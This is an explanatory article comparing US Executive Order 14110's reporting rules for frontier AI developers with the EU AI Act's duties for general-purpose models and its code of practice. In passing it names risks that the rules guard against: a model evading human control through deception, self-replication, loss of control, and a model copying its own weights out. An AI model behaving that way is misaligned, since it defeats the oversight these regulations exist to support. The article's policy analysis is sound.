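# Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models compared

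## The two instruments, their dates and their basic terms

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of it consisted of tasks for federal agencies. The Department of Commerce, for example, had to make the companies that build the largest AI models report to the government on their training runs, their security and their safety tests.

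The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Much of it covers particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition by the police. Chapter V sets the rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, with extra duties for companies that offer the most capable ones.

Only the European rules are law today. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he revoked that day. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) reproduces the full list and his notice to Congress.

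### An instruction to agencies and a law for companies

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to the agencies under his direction. The US Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but presidents since George Washington have done so, and their right to do so is widely accepted. An order cannot create legal power by itself. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the research service of the US Congress, traces the legal force of any order to either the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or a power that Congress has delegated to him.

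To require reports on AI models, Biden relied on a power delegated by the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information from industry for national defence. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require the reports, and the Secretary then placed the duty on the companies.

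An executive order can be issued quickly and undone just as quickly. A later president can generally revoke any order he disagrees with, as Richards pointed out two and a half years before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power Congress delegated to the president.

An EU regulation is legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, amend and adopt it. Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) makes a regulation "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so companies in Lisbon and Warsaw have the same duties under the same text. A directive binds each country to a result but lets national authorities choose how to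 achieve it.

Article 2 of the AI Act, reprinted in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *EU AI Act* (2024), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, so it applies to a San Francisco company that sells its model there. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasted the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most of what regulators around the world have adopted.

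EU legislation like the AI Act is slow to pass and slow to change. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later. The first amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took about eight months. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 and the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026. A future Commission would need the agreement of Parliament and the Council to repeal Chapter V.

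### The dates

| Date | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order | |
| January 2024 | Commerce uses the Defense Production Act to make developers report | The Commission decides to set up the AI Office, its supervisor for general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2024 | | The AI Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2024 | Commerce publishes a draft rule for regular reporting | |
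| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | |
| 2 August 2025 | | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | | The first amendments to the AI Act enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |

The American entry for January 2024 comes from the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), a fact sheet in which officials announced that agencies had finished every task with a 90-day deadline. The September document, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), was a proposal that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened for comment. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that collected the reports.

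The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the obligations in Chapter V for providers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the following year as a period of collaboration, especially with companies that had signed the code of practice, and gives August 2026 as the start of full enforcement. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

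Trump revoked the order more than six months before Chapter V began to apply, so no company ever had to comply with both at once. Any comparison of how they worked in practice has to be between about a year of American reporting and a later period of European supervision.

### Training compute

The United States and the EU both wanted their rules to cover the most capable models, and both sorted models partly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A floating-point number is a whole number with a limited number of digits, multiplied by a power of a fixed base. For example, 0.15625 is 5 × 2⁻⁵. Multiplying two such numbers counts as one FLOP.

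The order and the later AI Act define a floating-point operation in identical words, so they share that unit of computation. The order's thresholds, however, also counted integer operations.

FLOP here measures an amount of computation. Engineers also rate chips and data centres by speed, in operations per second, and the two measures are easy to confuse. A data centre that sustained 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations, which was the order's main reporting threshold. The AI Act's threshold for its upper tier is 10²⁵ operations.

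The EU AI Act uses training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, to help identify dangerous models. *Recital 111*, available on a site run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, explains why. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Roughly, the reasoning is that systemic risks come from unusually high capabilities, and people may understand the full range of those capabilities better once the model is on the market, which is late to start applying safety rules. Training compute was, at the time, one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities.

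Training compute can also be known early, because a developer has to plan and reserve computing power in advance, whereas a test score requires a model to test. The next recital, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, uses this fact to conclude that a provider can know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold.

The EU counts computation cumulatively across pre-training (the long first pass over bulk data), generating synthetic training data, fine-tuning, and anything else the developer does to raise the model's capabilities before deployment.

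This is a rough measure because better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer operations. As methods improve, a model just under a fixed threshold can do what only models well above it could do before. The recital therefore treats the threshold as an initial one, which the EU should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for the upper tier, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model does not belong there. Biden's order dealt with the same problem by making its numbers temporary. They applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, which the Secretary then had to update regularly.

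### Which models the definitions cover

Compute is only a stand-in in both texts. The definitions behind it are about capability.

The order's term was "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" is a word from export control for things with both civilian and military uses. To qualify, a model had to

- learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
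- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- be applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
- perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

In the three examples given, a model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; or evade human control through deception or obfuscation. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one that could help build a weapon still counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

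The AI Act has two tiers where the order had one. The lower tier covers general-purpose AI models, defined as those that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems. This definition does not mention danger or set a minimum size, though other EU texts suggest one. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), an analysis for the research organisation RAND, quotes a recital under which a model with a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training should count as general. A billion parameters is at most a tenth of the order's minimum. The Commission's later guidelines use 10²³ FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

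The upper tier, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, depends on two more definitions. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities shown by the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that build on the model. The marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

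The order's standard was absolute, because it depended on whether a model could do the dangerous tasks, while the EU's is relative to the best models available. A model that could walk a novice through making a nerve agent would still fit the American definition after newer models had overtaken it in every respect. It is doubtful that it would still have high-impact capabilities in the European sense, although the presumption from its training compute would hold until the Commission accepted an argument against it. Conversely, a model at the front of the field that was useless for weapons, hacking or deception would have high-impact capabilities by definition, but would probably have fallen outside the order's definition. Smith and colleagues judged in August 2024 that the exact standards for identifying risk were still "inchoate" on both sides, which seems fair.

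The order and the AI Act use different terms but cover some of the same harms. The Act's *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risk that closely match all three examples in the order: lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and problems of control. The recital also lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, loss of privacy and damage to democratic processes, none of which appears in the order's definition. A model that spread discriminatory hiring advice through thousands of companies could therefore pose a systemic risk in the EU, but it would hardly have been a security threat of the sort the order described.

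The order has whole paragraphs on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy, and even its definition of red-team testing (structured attempts to find a system's flaws) mentions discriminatory outputs. But Biden left such harms out of the one definition that the reporting requirements for models depended on, and those requirements rested on a defence statute. The AI Act has roughly the opposite gap. Its stated purposes are a working internal market and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, while Article 2 leaves national security to the member states and exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

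The definitions also apply at different stages of a model's development. The order applied to companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one, whether or not they meant to sell it. The AI Act's duties fall on a provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, to include some internal uses, such as when the model is essential to a service the company sells to others. A lab that trained an enormous model and used it only for its own experiments would have had to report it under the order, but on the AI Act's wording the model would not yet count as a general-purpose AI model.

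## What the US order made companies report, and the rule Commerce drafted

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set out the American reporting duties. It covered developers of potential dual-use foundation models and anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, a set of networked machines powerful enough to train such a model.

### What developers and cluster owners had to report

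Developers had to report any training they were doing or planning, so the government could learn of a model before it existed. They also had to describe the physical and digital protections against tampering with the training process. Someone who can alter the training data or code can plant a flaw that the developer may never notice.

Companies also had to report who owned each model's weights (its trained parameters), who possessed them, and how the company protected them. The weights might be in another firm's possession if the developer rented that firm's machines. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and can often remove its safeguards.

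Biden's order set no minimum standard for these security measures. A company that kept its weights on a poorly secured server could comply by accurately reporting how the server was protected.

Then there were the results of red-team tests, together with whatever the company had done to meet its safety objectives, such as changes that made the model do better on the tests. Biden wanted the testing to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, which had 270 days to write it. Until NIST did so, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects:

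- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that the model could replicate itself or spread.

The list does not fully match the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and deception, all of which are in the definition, although it includes self-replication, a concern related to deception. The wording about tools is broad enough that it arguably covers any AI agent that can book a flight.

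Cluster owners had to report only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, a cluster counted if its machines stood in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* gives the rated speed of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, as 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, about 50,500 H100s would reach the threshold.

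A list of clusters could help officials spot a developer that had failed to report a training run, but it would leave out some clusters capable of such a run. A cluster with half the speed that triggered reporting was exempt, and at its theoretical maximum it could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days.

### Reporting tests and running them

Both critics and supporters of the order sometimes described it as though it made companies test their models. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a critical brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, wrote of "AI model testing and reporting requirements". White House adviser Ben Buchanan, quoted in the insurance trade journal Carrier Management (2024), said the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release, and that companies "need to meet that bar".

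Section 4.2(a) contains no such bar. Before NIST issued its guidance, a company had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". A company that had done no red-team testing could comply by reporting that.

The wording is less clear for the period after NIST issues its guidance. Companies would then have to provide a model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". This could mean that every finished model must go through such testing, in which case a developer without results would be in breach.

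The narrower reading is better because Biden told NIST to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to conduct red-team tests, which is a strange word to use if the tests were compulsory. In October 2024, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) also still described the frameworks from NIST and its new AI safety institute as voluntary.

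The other reason is the statute behind the order. It lets the government obtain information, require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but it does not obviously let an official make a company run an experiment. Commerce could much more easily defend asking for the results of a biological-weapons test than telling a company to perform one.

The lack of a duty to run tests probably mattered less in practice than in law. Many of the leading AI companies had already agreed to make voluntary safety disclosures, as Morrison Foerster noted, and few would have wanted to tell the government that they had run no tests for bioweapons risks. The missing duty would have mattered most for a well-funded newcomer that had made no such promises.

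### From the president to the companies

Biden's order bound only the Commerce Department, which used section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4555) to bind the companies. That section lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he finds necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. It expressly covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

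According to the bureau's proposal in the Federal Register (2024), an earlier president delegated the power to Commerce in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and Commerce passed it on to BIS. Both delegations predate Biden's order, so BIS already had a working procedure for compulsory surveys of industry.

That procedure is in part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends a company a letter and a questionnaire, and the company must return a complete answer by the date in the letter. A non-disclosure agreement with a customer does not excuse the company from answering. BIS may exempt some recipients, including businesses less than a year old, though in AI even these can be large. It treats all answers as confidential. It can use a subpoena to compel an answer, and wilful refusal can bring criminal penalties. BIS may send a survey only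 if the survey's scope and purpose are consistent with the bureau's authority under the Defense Production Act.

Sections 4.2(c) and (d) directed Commerce to propose rules for US cloud providers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute for national emergencies with foreign causes. The rules would require providers to report foreign customers who trained large models and to ensure that foreign resellers verified their customers' identities. According to the White House, Commerce had proposed the reporting requirement by 29 January 2024.

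### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued its survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, spoke about it the same day at Stanford University. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), an article carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, reports her saying that the survey required companies to tell Commerce every time they trained a new large language model and to share the safety data "so we can review it". She did not explain what the government might do after reviewing it.

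The White House did not mention a survey when it announced the reporting requirement three days later. In September, an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, concluded that the announcement must have referred to the survey that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had by then described in its proposed rule. BIS called the survey mandatory in the proposal and a "pilot survey" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), though it could have been both.

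The confidentiality rule covers the companies' answers, so the only public record of them is one sentence in the Commerce Department's October statement. The department said companies had told it about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they possessed. It did not name the companies or say how many there were.

That sentence is puzzling because BIS had written only a month earlier that the order's main threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If so, developers were required to report test results for almost no model on the market. Either companies reported on models below the threshold, or they had tested larger ones that they had not yet released. BIS had chosen recipients that were developing or planning *potential* dual-use foundation models, which fits either explanation.

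Outside experts who wanted more oversight were fairly content with this first step. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the requirement proportionate, given how much companies were spending on training and what their chief executives were predicting. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thought the reports were important but wanted "much more".

### The proposed rule of September 2024

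Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide, so on 11 September 2024 BIS proposed adding a new section, 702.7, to its survey regulations. The section would have required companies to identify themselves to BIS, which until then had to work out which ones to contact.

The reporting duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons": US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A French company training a model in France would not have had to report to BIS, even if most of its customers were American. Whether the AI Act applies depends instead on where a provider sells.

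Two kinds of activity would have triggered a notice. One was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold set in the order. BIS applied it to "any AI model", whether or not the model was dangerous, so the developer of a weather model that large would also have had to send the email. The follow-up questions would then have been about dual-use foundation models. The order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and BIS left those to a separate survey.

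The other reporting trigger was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. BIS's draft rule dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so two buildings with a fast enough link between them could have counted as one cluster. It also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted clusters with slower networks.

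A third change roughly doubles the size of the smallest reportable cluster. BIS measured speed "without sparsity", a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often include sparsity in their ratings, as in the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Without it the chip is half as fast, so a cluster would have needed about 101,000 H100s to be reportable, rather than 50,500.

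Under the draft rule, a company with reportable activities would email BIS a notice of them every quarter, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, which had to cover the order's topics for developers but could go further, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If BIS only wanted clarification, the company would have seven days, which could be extended.

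A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this each quarter for seven consecutive quarters. It could then stop filing until it had a new activity to report.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the reporting thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. BIS did not show how it reached the estimate and had not yet written the detailed questions, so the figure is best treated as a guess. Even if the true figure were many times higher, the cost would matter little to a company that can afford a 10²⁶-operation training run.

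### One company's reporting year

Suppose BIS had finished the rule and it had applied throughout 2025. A hypothetical company in California plans a single training run above the threshold, on rented machines, from August to December. Its January notice would not have included the run, because it would have covered plans only up to July.

| Date | Event | Limit in the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company notifies BIS of the run it plans for August | Quarterly notice covering plans up to 15 October |
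| 28 April | BIS sends its questions | |
| 28 May | Last day to answer | 30 days |
| 4 June | BIS finds an answer incomplete | |
| 18 June | Last day to send a corrected version | 14 days |
| 23 June | BIS asks the company to clarify a point | |
| 30 June | Last day to clarify | 7 days, unless BIS extends it |
| 15 July | Second notice, with the run still ahead | Quarterly notice |
| 15 October | Third notice, with the run under way | Quarterly notice |
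| 15 January 2026 | Fourth notice, covering the quarter in which the run ended | Quarterly notice |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | The company confirms each quarter that it has nothing to report | Seven quarters |

The company sends eleven quarterly emails over two and a half years for one training run. BIS also sends questions after every notice of an activity, so the cycle of answers, corrections and clarifications could repeat four times.

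The test results, which officials talked about most, would arrive last, because there is little to red-team while a model is still in training. Suppose a company tests the finished model over the new year, sends its fourth notice on 15 January and releases the model on 20 January. If BIS takes ten days to send questions, the answers are not due until late February. The model would have been on the market for a month before the company had to give BIS any test results from the finished version. The draft did not make release depend on reporting or give BIS power to approve or block a model. Buchanan hoped to know that systems were safe before release, but under the draft that would have depended on lucky timing or the company's cooperation.

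### What became of the rule

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular how often companies should report and how it should store information that it called "extremely sensitive". *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, asked for a voluntary channel through which employees and outsiders could also report, which would have given BIS a source other than the companies. The free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the proposal.

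BIS issued no final rule in the 101 days between the end of the comment period and Trump's return to office. Once Trump revoked the order, BIS had no instruction left to carry out. The official online code, eCFR's *Title 15*, showed part 702 still ending at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026, so the proposed section 702.7 had not become law. BIS also seems not to have formally withdrawn the proposal, since it is the only document that FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists.

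A withdrawal notice would have changed very little, because a proposed rule is not binding. The older survey regulations matter more because they do not depend on Biden's order. BIS could in principle send AI companies another compulsory survey under any president, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act. Congress had reauthorised it 53 times by late 2023, according to Morrison Foerster.

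### Whether a defence-supply law reached AI safety

Congress passed the Defense Production Act at the start of the Korean War so that the government could get steel, weapons and other supplies when it needed them. Republicans in Congress soon questioned the Act's relevance to AI. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported a December hearing at which Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent. She said he had invoked it to require AI reports but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production.

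Representative Jay Obernolte raised the legal point directly with Raimondo. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* transcribes the exchange. Obernolte said that the country was not at war and that the companies in question had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo replied that "it's not tanks and missiles" any more, and that AI, data centres, satellites and drones were all technology. This is a fairly weak legal argument, because plenty of other things are technology too.

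Mehra made the fullest case against the order. She accepted that section 705 is broad, but pointed out that the president may use it only to enforce or administer the Act, which is about the supply of things the national defence needs. Past presidents had used the Act's powers for minerals, an oil pipeline, synthetic fuels and ventilators, but AI was not in short supply. She expected a court to look for a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the statute, as a federal appeals court had done when it reviewed an order President Clinton had issued under a procurement law. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress granted a power of great economic or political significance unless it did so clearly.

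BIS had given its answer four months earlier, in the preamble to the proposed rule. It said the defence industry uses AI in aircraft, missile launchers, satellites, radar and software that detects cyberattacks. If arms makers are going to depend on the largest models, BIS argued, the government needs to know how many American companies can build them and whether to stimulate more development. It also needs test results, because a model that behaves unpredictably could cause a fatal accident inside a weapon, and security details, because an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model. Because adversaries and terrorists might also use such models, the government needs to know what dangerous capabilities developers have found so that it can prepare the defence industry.

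Most of this is a reasonable use of a power to study industry, and it supplies much of the connection that Mehra found missing. Several of the passages she quoted against the reporting duties, on discrimination, displaced workers and the labelling of AI content, come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2 has its own purpose clause, which refers to the national defence and critical infrastructure.

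Congress had also broadened the Act's definition of national defence, according to Nicastro's (2024) testimony for a House committee. The definition now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

BIS's argument is weakest at its last step. Reports on whether a chatbot helps terrorists make a pathogen are useful for public safety, but their connection to the defence industry's capacity is indirect. BIS wrote that such results would show whether "investments in the defense industrial base are needed". By that logic, it could demand the safety tests of almost any product that an enemy might misuse. At a March 2024 House hearing covered by The Washington Times (2024), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, objected that the government would be watching a whole industry for risks unrelated to production. Buchanan's remark about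 a safety bar would have supported his objection.

The major questions argument looks weaker. Mehra conceded that she had no dollar figures for the cost of compliance, and a questionnaire for at most 15 rich companies is minor compared with the sweeping regulations courts have struck down on this ground. BIS would probably have won a case about reporting alone. It would have been much more likely to lose if it had tried to order tests or delay a release under the same section.

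No court ruled on the matter before Trump revoked the order. The argument returned in February 2026 with the parties reversed, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make the AI company Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explained that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which lets the government compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts. Biden had used only the information power in Title VII, and Rozenshtein called the change "an enormous escalation". He also thought Biden's precedent had made it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

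## What the AI Act requires of providers, and the code that spells it out

Under Biden's order, an AI company had to report to the government only if BIS sent it a survey, so a company that BIS overlooked did not have to report anything.

The AI Act binds providers directly. A company that places a systemic-risk model on the EU market must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, even if the Commission doesn't know about the company. The duties apply wherever the company is based, and only new legislation can repeal them.

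The Act's obligations also apply to a company that sells a chatbot without releasing the model behind it. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider that builds its model into its own product has normally placed the model on the market as well. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model is a systemic-risk model.

The American method had one advantage for companies, because a questionnaire makes clear what they have to answer. The AI Act applies without anyone sending a letter, so each company has to work out for itself what the law requires, and the Act's main article on dangerous models is short and very general.

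### The duties of every provider

The lower tier mostly requires documentation. Article 53, whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, ready for the authorities. Providers must also tell companies that build on the model enough to understand what it can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53 unless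 the model is a systemic-risk model.

### The four extra duties in Article 55

Providers of systemic-risk models have four more duties, all in the first paragraph of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which is roughly what the order called red-team testing. The order did not clearly require either. "Standardised" and "state of the art" are in some tension, because standard protocols take years to agree on and the state of the art in AI testing changes within months.

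They must also assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level". Because the duty covers possible risks, a provider cannot wait for proof that its model is dangerous. It covers risks from developing the model as well as from selling and using it, so a provider has to consider what could go wrong during training, such as a theft of the weights. Article 55 does not specify how small a risk has to be before the provider may stop reducing it.

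The other two duties are to track and report serious incidents, for which the order had no equivalent, and to ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on. The order only required a company to describe its security, but a company with poor security violates Article 55 even if it describes that security accurately.

The AI Act does not specify what level of security is adequate against a foreign intelligence service, or how many red-teamers a state-of-the-art evaluation needs and for how long. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission acknowledges in its FAQ, and a company that wants to release a model next month cannot wait for a judgment. Article 55 therefore lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, until the EU publishes a formal technical standard.

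### How the code came about

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about two months late and after three drafts, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, according to the Commission's announcement, reprinted in Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

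The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three chapters. Two, on transparency and copyright, cover the duties in Article 53. The third, on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), covers Article 55 and is the one that matters here. It contains ten commitments and breaks them down into more specific measures.

The code is voluntary and creates no legal duties of its own. A court would not punish a company for signing the code and then ignoring part of it. But the company would lose its easiest way of showing that it complies with Article 55, and the Commission can fine it for breaching that article.

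### The safety framework and the four named risks

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, its standing plan for managing systemic risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published similar documents before the code existed. The framework has to explain how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will add as its models become more capable, and who in the company is responsible. It must also forecast when a model will reach the next level of danger, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

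The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. Four risks are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

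The first three are close to the three examples in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Signatories must also consider a longer list of other harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. A company must always include the risk of bioweapons, but it has to include a harm from the longer list only if it concludes that the risk is systemic for its model. In this respect the code brought European practice closer to the American order than the AI Act's recitals would suggest.

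For each risk, the company has to gather outside information, test the model, work out how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be as loose as "moderate" or as exact as a percentage range and a sum in euros. The tests have to include some open-ended exploration, and the testers have to make a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do, because a model could otherwise look harmless only because they prompted it badly.

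### Deciding whether to go ahead

The company compares its findings with its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. For bioweapons, for example, the lowest tier might cover models that give no more help than a textbook, the next those that speed up a trained biologist, and the highest those that can guide a novice. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so that the company has thought about capabilities the model may gain later.

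The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities, models can improve after testing, and users can get around safeguards. It may go ahead only if the risk is still acceptable with that margin. Otherwise it must restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule also covers development and use, so it could in principle require a company to halt a training run.

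This is much closer than anything in the order to the "bar" that the White House adviser Ben Buchanan described. But each company sets its own bar, though it has to justify its criteria to the AI Office. The code does not set a maximum acceptable probability for, say, an engineered pandemic.

The code is more definite about security. Every signatory must plan for attackers from outside government, described as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. It must also plan for insiders, including the model itself if it tries to copy its own weights elsewhere, and for any other attackers it expects. For a leading lab, those would presumably include foreign governments. A model weaker than one anybody can already download is exempt, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

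### Outside evaluators and the model report

Signatories must generally involve outside evaluators before release. A company that used none must explain to the AI Office which of two permitted exceptions applied. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

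An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. BIS's draft rule had nothing similar.

The company brings all this together in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office. In the report, the company explains why it thinks the risks are acceptable and what would change its mind. It also includes all the relevant test results, the safeguards and their limitations, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. For each relevant test, it must attach at least five random samples of testers' inputs and the model's outputs, which makes it harder to show officials only the most reassuring examples.

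If the hypothetical Californian company from the previous section had signed the code and released its model in Europe and the United States on the same day, it could have followed this timetable.

| Date | Step under the code |
|---|---|
| 11 August 2025 | The company notifies the Commission that its model will reach the upper tier |
| 8 September 2025 | Last day to approve its framework |
| 15 September 2025 | Last day to give the AI Office a copy, if approval came on 8 September |
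| 20 January 2026 | The company releases the model and its report is due |
| 10 February 2026 | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office accepts a delay |
| 20 July 2026 | Updated report due, if the original came on release day, the model is still among the company's most capable and it has changed |
| 20 January 2027 | Last day to review the framework |

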